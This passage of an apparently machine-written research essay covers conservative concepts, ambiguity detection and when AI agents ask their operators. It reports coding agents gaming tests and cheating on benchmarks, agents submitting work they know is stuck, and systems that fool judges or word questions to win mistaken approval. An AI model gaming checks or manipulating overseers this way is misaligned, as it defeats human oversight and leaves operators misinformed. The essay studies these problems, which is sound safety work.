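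### Christiano's doubt

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano (2016) proposed the more ordinary approach of keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making the object most likely to be one. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would have the same effect. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the most probable burrito might be absurdly fresh. It might also be a weird object whose appearance somehow makes people certain it is a burrito. He agreed that considering enough hypotheses might produce conservatism automatically, but thought designing for it directly might be easier in systems that weren't far above human level.

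Three days later, Christiano (2016) questioned whether conservative concepts needed separate work. He felt hopeless about a system extending "burrito" from examples exactly as people intended. But suppose people can run a process that judges burritos, and a burrito is defined as whatever that process would accept given enough time. A system that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then earn a high reward by making only those, so ordinary learning should give it an incentive to be careful.

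Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system couldn't seize, or fool with an unknown poison. Christiano answered that the key question was how powerful the judge had to be. A judge that checks only 1 percent of the burritos can use 50 times as many resources on each check as the producer uses on each burrito, and still increase total resource use by only half. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the producer would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

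Christiano's argument seems right if the judge is good enough. But if the system can fool the judge, "definitely a burrito" and "definitely passes" become different concepts, and training rewards the system for meeting the second.

### How often models pass the check without doing the task

Developers now train coding agents by rewarding them when their code passes automated tests. The written specification describes the outcome the developers want, but the tests determine which outcomes are rewarded.

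Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from coding tasks whose tests deliberately conflicted with the specification. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which uses smaller programming problems. They made two versions of each task, one with an expected answer changed to contradict the specification and one with an added test that contradicted an existing test. A model could pass only by violating the specification, so the ideal score was zero.

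GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed answer. Models in these runs had strict instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Under the loosest instructions, which were to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 1 percent under the strict ones. Some of that 92 percent probably reflects unclear instructions, but the 54 percent on SWE-bench can't be explained that way because those runs used the strict instructions. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also hurt honest performance.

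The models tested in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025 or earlier. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks, some by much newer models. Language-model judges looked for "unearned" passes and counted one as a violation only if they found evidence of deliberate cheating that affected the grade or was meant to affect it. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks.

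| Model | Tasks | Passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Legitimate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5 but did more of them properly. Opus 4.7's results are hard to compare with the others because it had three attempts at each task and they had one. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent improvement to better alignment, because the test setups also differed in whether models could access the reference solutions. In their matched comparisons on the other four benchmarks, the violation rate never exceeded 13 percent.

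Rates for the same model also vary a lot between tests. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which set very long software jobs, only 0.5 percent of Opus 4.7's attempts ended with an exploit in the submitted work, compared with 26 percent of GPT-5.5's and 10.2 percent of all 1,300 attempts. The benchmark's defenses caught every exploit that the audit identified. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and measured an overall cheating rate of 57.1 percent, with rates for individual agents ranging from 20.8 to 76.1 percent.

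*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to get them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That would fit the strawberry example, although the attempts alone don't show where the habit came from.

A model can also pass a check without finishing the task, even when it isn't cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores grew by about 28 percentage points for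 every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but some of it is probably ordinary bad engineering, especially since weaker models had larger gaps. In either case, an operator who relied on the visible tests would wrongly think the job was done.

Better checks help, but closing one shortcut may leave another open, a concern also raised on Arbital about forbidden concepts. Luo and colleagues repaired a task to block a known exploit, but one of seven new attempts reached the protected material another way. In a different task, reconstructing a robot's design, three models originally passed by retrieving an existing description. After Luo and colleagues cut off outside network access, one of the models' nine new attempts passed.

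## Detecting that an instruction is ambiguous

The strawberry examples fit at least three concepts: the fruit on the pedestal, User2's belief about it, and the press of the button. A system that noticed this could ask its operator which one she meant. A new case is inductively ambiguous when several reasonably simple concepts fit the examples so far but disagree about that case. In the 2016 talk that MIRI published, Jessica Taylor gave the example of a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs. Nothing in those pictures settles whether a wild cat is a cat, and she wanted the classifier to say so instead of guessing. (Whether an ambiguity is worth interrupting the operator for is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

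### The tank parable

The usual illustration is a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot enemy tanks hiding in a forest. In the version from Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, the photographers took every picture of tanks on a sunny day and every picture of the empty field on a cloudy one, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to the early 1990s, which differ on the decade, the army, the weather and how anyone found the mistake. One person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. None leads back to a primary source. The most likely origin is a meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a tank-detecting network and suggested from the audience that it had only learned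 to recognize brightness, but nobody seems to have checked. The project he probably heard about had a processing step that removes overall brightness from the pictures, so its network may have been unable to make that mistake.

Taylor and colleagues also use the tank story, and they add a less famous case with a better source. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told them that people in his laboratory had once prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs very accurately by using the size of the bubbles in the slides.

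### Why the simplest concept wins

A simple program can measure brightness by adding up pixel values, but recognizing a half-hidden tank takes a much more complex one. If both concepts fit every example, a learner that prefers simple concepts will pick brightness. Without some such preference, it could just memorize the photos. People find "tank" the obvious answer because they know why an army would want the pictures, but the pictures don't contain that information.

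Asking questions doesn't help if the system asks the wrong ones. Arbital describes a system that has learned to recognize brightness instead of tanks. To find out exactly how bright a picture must be, it shows its user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user says that none of them are tanks, and the system concludes that only very sunny pictures count as tanks. It now has a more precise version of the wrong concept. A bright photo of an empty field would have exposed the mistake, but the system has no reason to pick that photo unless it is still considering concepts other than brightness.

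Arbital suggests a few ways to find other concepts. Designers could block the algorithm from learning brightness again and see whether it finds a substantially different concept that also fits. Or the system could look for anything the positive examples have in common that its current concept leaves out. Arbital offers these as research ideas and doesn't give an algorithm for them.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

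If the system starts with a list of possible concepts, the problem becomes much easier. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a type of learner, KWIK for short, that may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times but must otherwise be right. Their simplest general version works like this:

1. The system starts with a finite set H of hypotheses.
2. When a new case arrives, it works out what each remaining hypothesis says about it.
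3. If they all agree, it gives that answer.
4. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and someone tells it the correct answer.
5. It deletes every hypothesis that got the case wrong, then waits for the next one.

Suppose the system has three hypotheses about which photos its user wants, and the right one is "contains a tank".

| Photo | "Contains a tank" | "Is bright" | "Contains a tank and is bright" | What the system does |
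|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, with a tank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers yes |
| Bright, no tank | No | Yes | No | Asks, learns that the answer is no, deletes "is bright" |
| Dim, no tank | No | Deleted | No | Answers no |
| Dim, with a tank | Yes | Deleted | No | Asks, learns that the answer is yes, deletes "contains a tank and is bright" |

From then on it never needs to ask. It asked twice, the maximum possible. If the dim photo of a tank had come first, one question would have eliminated both wrong hypotheses.

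The limit follows from step 4. The system asks only when two hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them is wrong and the correct answer eliminates it:

|H after a question| ≤ |H before it| − 1.

The right hypothesis is never eliminated, so the set always has at least one member. The system can therefore ask at most |H| − 1 questions, even if an adversary chooses the photos.

A good list of hypotheses can save a lot of questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorized the result for each group might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so 89 questions are enough.

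Li and colleagues developed the method for agents that explore. In their example, an agent travels repeatedly between two points by one of three routes. It tries the middle route and, from what it saw there, estimates that the middle route costs 13 and the others 14 each. It then takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs 12. A KWIK agent detects that its data don't determine the cost of the top route, so it tries that route. Trying the unknown could be the wrong reaction for a task-limited system, so Taylor and colleagues keep the detection method but have the system ask a person instead.

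### When no hypothesis is right

The guarantee depends mainly on realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is correct. Suppose the user wants only photos of enemy tanks, but none of the three hypotheses distinguishes enemy tanks from friendly ones. A sunny photo of a friendly tank counts as a match under all three, so the system wrongly answers yes without asking the user.

The system won't discover the problem later either. It learns the correct answer only when it asks, and it asks only when some of its hypotheses predict yes and others predict no, so at least one hypothesis always matches the answer. After at most two questions, it never asks again and keeps selecting friendly tanks. If there are more than two possible answers, it can sometimes discover the problem, because the correct answer may be one that none of its hypotheses predicted. An operator therefore can't conclude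 from the absence of questions that the system has understood her.

In her talk, Taylor called realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the system's hypotheses, one of the main problems with the method. The real world is too large to fit inside the system as a hypothesis. Li and colleagues left open the case where the truth lies outside the set. According to Taylor and colleagues, a later extension handles some such cases, but the number of questions the system asks can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when every hypothesis is a simple linear formula.

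The other assumptions also cost something when they fail. If the operator answers one question wrongly, the system deletes the right hypothesis and can't get it back. A version that tolerates unreliable answers has to ask for many of them. To estimate a single probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, the method of Li and colleagues needs

(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

answers. That is 738 answers for an accuracy of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of failure.

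Some ordinary concepts also take a huge number of questions to learn without mistakes. Suppose a burrito is acceptable only if it passes every test on some unknown list drawn from 40 yes-or-no tests. A learner that is allowed to guess wrong will make at most 41 mistakes while learning the list. A KWIK learner may need to ask on the order of 2²⁰ (about a million) questions, because it can't reject a burrito until it is certain, and it may learn very little about the others from each unacceptable burrito it asks about.

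### Degrees of belief

A Bayesian system gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Taylor and colleagues note that such a system could become uncertain about the ambiguous photos, and only those, if it had a variable for how much the light matters. Finding the right variables is hard in practice. Ordinary neural networks don't flag ambiguities by default and are known to be overconfident.

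Even with the right hypotheses, whether the system asks depends on their starting probabilities. If it thinks "is bright" is 60 percent likely and "contains a tank" 40 percent, it will be unsure about a sunny photo of an empty field and can ask. But a strong preference for simple concepts might give "is bright" 99.9 percent, and the system would then be just as confident that the empty field counts. A KWIK learner would still ask about this photo, because it asks whenever hypotheses that fit the examples disagree, however improbable some of them are.

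Taylor's talk describes a compromise between the two. Let Q be the system's starting probabilities and P the ones it ideally ought to have. She assumes that Q contains a "grain of truth", meaning that for every possible rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k,

where k is a constant. The system may be badly wrong about how likely a rule is, but by no more than a factor of k. It follows that any disaster is at most k times as likely under P as under Q, which resembles the bound for quantilizers. With k = 1,000, a system that wants to keep the real risk below 1 percent has to ask whenever its own estimate exceeds 1 in 100,000. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a system could do pretty well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophes, at least in some settings. Her approach no longer needs one specific hypothesis to be exactly right, but someone still has to choose k.

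*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach. Its agent starts from a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable description of the world, and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks toward zero over time. It also proves that the agent's own optimizing won't cause any given event that has a simple description before a mentor has caused it, so if no mentor ever causes such a disaster, the agent's optimizing won't either. A version that a computer could run is still future work, as is a way to stop the agent from building an unsafe successor.

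### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction also works with models whose uncertainty estimates are unreliable. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. For example, an engineer could take 99 photos with known labels and record the model's score for the correct label of each. She then ranks these scores from best to worst and uses the 95th as a cutoff. For a new photo, the system returns every label whose score is no worse than the cutoff. If the set contains both "tank" and "no tank", the photo is ambiguous and the system asks for clarification.

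*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies this to a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model proposes several possible next steps, and conformal prediction discards those that are too improbable. If only one step remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks a person for help. For example, if the robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl is meant.

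The guarantee doesn't require a correct hypothesis, but it requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Specifically, all the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. A system's own actions can break this condition. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that learns about the classifier and starts disguising its tanks. They also consider a 95 percent success rate far too low where one error could be very harmful. That rate is also an average over all cases, so most of the errors may occur in unusual cases, where the operator most needs the system to ask a question.

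### When mistakes are permanent

Most learning theory allows a system to try things and recover from its errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can't recover. In each round it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, the chance of getting through all T rounds is

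μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

As with a quantilizer that does many jobs, small risks add up.

The first, negative result is that in the worst case, any agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and each wrong guess adds a little risk.

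Plaut and colleagues avoid this result with two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. The second, which they call "local generalization", is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent takes the mentor's action from situation x′ and uses it in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right action by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

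The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action, then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero.

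Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also do a job well where some actions permanently rule out others. They believe theirs may be the first proof that an agent can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without starting over.

The agent may take a very long time to become self-sufficient, though. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the 2025 bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving out constants, the bound over a million rounds is about 3 percent when n = 1, 53 percent when n = 10, and 93 percent when n = 100. A real agent might ask far less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

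The method also relies on a good measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues discuss two X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimeters, a good measure would have to treat the spots as very different. They argue that the agent only has to recognize unfamiliar situations, which should be easier than building a full description of them. But the tank problem can recur if the measure depends mostly on brightness, because a sunny photo of an empty field is then very close to a sunny photo of a tank, and the agent doesn't ask. The method rules out such a measure by assuming local generalization, but designers would still have to find a measure that satisfies this assumption.

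### What language models notice

Readers of the Arbital entry disagreed about whether a capable system would need special methods. One commenter thought a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about a puzzling photo, so the problem would be motivating the system to ask. The reply was that a system still learning what a user is, or what one wants, can't rely on having already solved that problem. The commenter agreed, but thought easier inferences could guide harder ones if designers were careful about the order.

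Language models make the commenter's view more plausible, since they are trained on a great deal of text about tanks, weather and armies before they receive any instruction. But they are still unreliable at judging their own abilities. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases. In budget tests by Lin and colleagues (2026), models still predicted success late in attempts that went on to fail. Both results concern whether a model can judge its own abilities, which is related to detecting ambiguity but is a different skill. A model might be able to write either of two programs and still not notice that the request fits both.

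*ImpossibleBench* comes closer because its tasks contained a real conflict between the specification and the tests. But we can't tell from GPT-5's high pass rates on the SWE-bench tasks whether the model missed the conflict or saw it and carried on. A better ambiguity detector would help only if the model missed it.

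## When and how to ask the operator

A system that notices an ambiguity still has to decide whether to interrupt its operator about it. The simplest rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. Let p be the chance that the system gets a detail wrong if it doesn't ask, L the loss if that happens, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. The system should ask when

p · L > c.

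Suppose an operator tells a system to paint her old car pink in the garage, and each question takes $5 worth of her time. All the numbers here are invented.

| Uncertain detail | Chance of error | Loss | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which shade of pink she wants | 0.2 | $10 | $2 | No |
| Which of two old cars she means | 0.1 | $2,000 | $200 | Yes |
| Whether anyone sleeps above the garage, where fumes could kill them | 0.001 | $5,000,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

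The most valuable question by far is whether anyone sleeps above the garage, even though the system is 99.9 percent sure that nobody does. A system that asked only when it was less than 95 percent sure would ask about the shade but not about the fumes.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a cruder version of this trade-off. They removed several necessary details from each task and let the model ask for them. A question about a missing detail earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. Under this scoring, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of finding a missing detail. The model also earned a final reward equal to the share of missing details it had found, which lowers the threshold to about 15 percent in a task with four of them. The reward has no term for L. This is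 harmless in *HiL-Bench*, where a single undiscovered detail is enough to fail the task, but in other tasks it would give a question about the shade of pink the same reward as one about the fumes.

### Losses the system can't estimate

L depends on what the operator cares about, and the system is often unsure what that is. The system might price a mistake about the two cars at $2,000, the cost of a new paint job, without knowing that one of them belonged to the operator's late father and still has his lettering on the door. It could ask her how bad each possible mistake would be, but then it would need a rule for when to ask those questions too.

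The rule is not useful when the loss is very uncertain. If the chance of error is 0.001 and the loss could be anything from $1,000 to $10 million, the expected loss is between $1 and $10,000. If a question costs $5, the system should ask at the high end of that range but not at the low end. Designers can partly avoid this problem by requiring the system to ask before any irreversible action, whatever its estimate, though it will then ask some unnecessary questions.

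### Too many questions

The system also applies the rule to each question separately. If a large job has 400 uncertain details, each with an expected loss of $10, then under the rule the system should ask about all 400. At five minutes each, answering them would take the operator more than 33 hours, and her last answers would probably be less careful than her first.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tested whether fewer questions could do the same work. They took bug reports from real software projects and had GPT-5 rewrite them with some of the information left out. One model asked all its questions in a single round, GPT-5 answered them from the original report, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug. On 250 reports, the results were:

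| Who asked | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the original report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, leading by three bugs, and asked 41 percent fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that the original report could answer and that concerned the most useful kinds of information, especially error messages. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent. They concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3 to 34.1 percent, and GPT-5 nano, with an even lower share, still got 29.6 percent of the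 bugs fixed.

A system could also interrupt its operator less by asking everything at the start, but it often doesn't know what to ask until it has begun. In *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for about 61 percent of the missing details in database tasks when it could explore the database, and for about 11 percent when it had only the written request.

### Approval by habit

An operator who answers a question may not have thought about it. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.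 Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This changes the rule for asking. If the operator catches only a fraction r of the mistakes put in front of her, a question is worth asking only when

r · p · L > c.

With an expected loss of $100, a question is worth $17 when r is 0.17 but only $5 when r is 0.05, and $5 is no more than the question costs. Each unnecessary question may therefore make later, necessary ones less valuable.

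The testers had no stake in the code, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results in support of a change to its product. But its figures for ordinary users also suggest that the kind of question matters. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of these users probably prefer a different approach rather than see a danger, but their rejections still show that people read the plans they are asked to approve. One question about a plan therefore looks like a better use of an operator's attention than fifty about single commands.

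### Questions chosen for their answers

A system can also manipulate the operator through its questions. Arbital lists avoiding such manipulation among the standard problems with having an AI consult its user. It also names the harder problem of getting a system to explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever explanation they would rate highest.

Suppose the car painter wants to use a cheap paint with dangerous fumes. If it asks, "May I use a paint whose fumes are dangerous indoors?", it expects a yes 20 percent of the time. If it asks, "May I use a professional paint that saves you $200?", it expects a yes 95 percent of the time. Both descriptions are true, but a system that chooses its wording by how likely it is to get permission will choose the second. It might also learn to put the request after fifty routine ones. This can happen without any intention to deceive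 if the system's score depends on the operator's answer and the system searches over ways to ask.

Designers can reduce this incentive by rewarding a question for the uncertainty it resolves. The training reward in *HiL-Bench* has this property, since a question about a missing detail earns the same amount whatever the answer turns out to be. The incentive returns if the system also earns a reward for finishing the job and some answers make the job easier. (A more drastic remedy, which a later section covers, is to keep the system from modeling its operators in any detail.)

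### The case for predicting the answer

If operators are slow, tired and easy to mislead, a system might do better to predict their answers than to ask for them. Christiano's pseudo-genie would do this and consult a real person only occasionally.

He thought that real consultation would soon become impractical because decisions nest. To answer a hard question well, a person may need help from other AI systems, and those systems have questions of their own. Suppose answering one question means consulting systems that ask ten more, and so on for three levels. People then have to answer

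1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

questions to settle the original one. If the systems put only 1 percent of their questions to a person and predict the rest, each level adds an average of a tenth as many real questions as the level above it:

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 1.111.

Christiano made two claims on Arbital about the safety of this arrangement:

- The weak claim is the one already described, that the conversion adds no catastrophic failures except through inaccurate predictions.
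- The strong claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, an ordinary inaccuracy won't cause a catastrophe. Unless the original genie would have failed, the pseudo-genie has to make a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong.

He set aside one exception to the strong claim. The AI might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the human, and so predict bizarre answers.

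Christiano defended the strong claim mainly by arguing that most mistakes about people are harmless. A pseudo-genie that misjudges what its user wants will do things that are not quite right, as any system with imperfect knowledge does. But it would hardly ever predict that the user would give an order leading to the user's own death, and it can avoid that mistake without a complete theory of human values. Christiano doubted that "losing effective control of the machines that I've built" was a much subtler outcome than dying. He also thought a classifier could learn to flag most instructions that a person would strongly object to.

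### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky expected some parts of what people want to be far easier to learn than others. A cautious genie might make a burrito with few side effects and report any large ones, even though it couldn't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. A person could then judge the large effects. The genie could replace that person only if it also learned the harder parts.

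In a reply, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", then described several things that could go wrong.

If the pseudo-genie predicts the operator's answers to the first 99 questions and asks her only the hundredth, she has to judge a project she hasn't followed. In a real project, she would have seen the previous 99 questions.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose the original genie gives its operator ten chances to notice a serious problem, and she has a 30 percent chance of noticing it each time. If the chances are independent, she misses it all ten times only 2.8 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). A pseudo-genie that always predicts her most likely response will predict all ten times that she notices nothing, even though each prediction is reasonable. Yudkowsky thought this case unlikely because a person's oversights tend to be correlated. He worried more about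 an objection that comes up only once in about a hundred rounds. Christiano could answer that if she has been silent for 99 rounds, a good predictor should expect her to speak in the last one. But a predictor with gaps might fail to predict this, and the problem might instead be a slow decline over a million simulated rounds, with no last round in which to expect her objection.

A pseudo-genie could avoid the simplest version of this error by drawing its predictions at random in proportion to their probability. An objection with a 1 percent chance would then come up about once in a hundred rounds, though it might still come up in the wrong round.

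Another weakness of the strong claim is that "obviously and badly wrong" depends on who is judging. In Yudkowsky's example of the ten barrels, the wrong guess about the last one is absurd only to someone who can look inside. The barrels stand for questions of value where earlier answers don't determine the next one. Christiano had suggested that people would be needed only while they were better than the AI at something, such as understanding other people. Yudkowsky agreed about early genies. About later ones, he added that people also settle questions with several consistent answers, such as how an agent should respond to blackmail, and that superhuman skill at well-specified problems doesn't settle these.

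Yudkowsky's most serious objection is that something in the system may search for a proposal that the operator would approve by mistake, and the system may correctly predict that she would say yes to a plan that kills her. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if the system optimized its plans to avoid looking objectionable, but thought a design should never allow such optimization. Yudkowsky replied that a design that did useful, world-changing work and never killed anyone except through a factual error would solve the main problem of friendly AI in principle, but he didn't think Christiano had presented one.

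This objection doesn't refute the weak claim, because it also applies to a genie that asks real people. The original genie is already unsafe if it searches for plans its operator will wrongly approve. But the conversion can make the problem worse, because a real operator can answer perhaps a few hundred questions, while a system can test millions of proposals against a model of her until it finds one she would approve by mistake. To avoid this, the pseudo-genie would have to ask its model of her only what the original genie would have asked her.

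By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agreed on the weak claim. Yudkowsky thought that if a genie could reliably predict its orders, and its builders could know this, turning it into a pseudo-genie would probably take much less work than building it had. He insisted only that a good prediction must be accurate, not just reasonable given past data. They still disagreed about whether the AIs worth building would predict people that well. Christiano considered the conversion roughly one of ten steps in his own approach, and attributed most of their practical disagreements to different styles of research.

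Claude Code now does something similar on a small scale in its "auto mode", which Anthropic introduced to replace most permission requests. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. This partly supports Christiano, since an automatic judge did far better than the people it replaced. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the test resembles his example of predicting that a user doesn't want to die and provides little evidence about unusual cases like the tenth barrel.

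### How much asking helps

Several research groups have measured the value of asking by removing information from software tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 bug reports. Agents worked from the full report, a short summary, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. When the instructions required agents to ask questions, success rose by up to 74 percent compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89 percent of its full-report performance, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54 percent.

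Agents rarely asked unless told to. In a second experiment, *Ambig-SWE* gave them either the full report or the summary and let them decide whether to ask. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask for 44 percent of the summaries and asked needlessly for 8 percent of the full reports. When the instructions called questions critical to success, these rates fell to 18 and 3 percent. The same instructions made Llama 3.1 ask nearly every time, including for 93 percent of the full reports, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.

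These models are old now, but newer ones have had similar difficulties. *HiL-Bench* contains 300 tasks, each with three to five details that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. A simulated human reveals a detail only if the agent asks about it specifically. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs that had paid at least $4,000 each. The agents had explicit instructions to question a simulated client first, and then had to write the software without further help. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed, with three attempts per task in *HiL-Bench*.

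| Benchmark and agent | Without questions | With questions | With complete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HiL-Bench*, database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 39.3 | 90.7 |
| *HiL-Bench*, software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 9.4 | 69.1 |
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The *HiL-Bench* scores are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task about 14 percent of the time. Its chance of finding all four in at least one of three attempts would be about 36 percent, which is close to its actual score. It was still the best of the four models on those tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14 percent of the gaps and completed 5.3 percent of the tasks.

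Some agents notice that they need help and don't ask for it. In 45 percent of the failures that an automated judge classed as alignment problems, Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Better detection of ambiguity wouldn't have helped in those cases. Training might help, since the reward described above improved both the questions and the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa.

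Getting an answer doesn't guarantee understanding it, either. After conversations with the client, the nine models in *SWE-Clar* took a separate test on what the client wanted. They gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. GPT-6 Astra did best overall but completed only 67 of the 100 tasks.

All four studies use language models to play the human. These simulated users always reply and never get tired, so the results probably overstate what an agent would gain by asking a real person.

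### How often agents ask in practice

Field data come mostly from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across 500,000 sessions. Both happened more often on more complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

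Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, while warning that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A feature that has Claude plan before acting may also have affected the counts. And many of its stops had little to do with unclear orders. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
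|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
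| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

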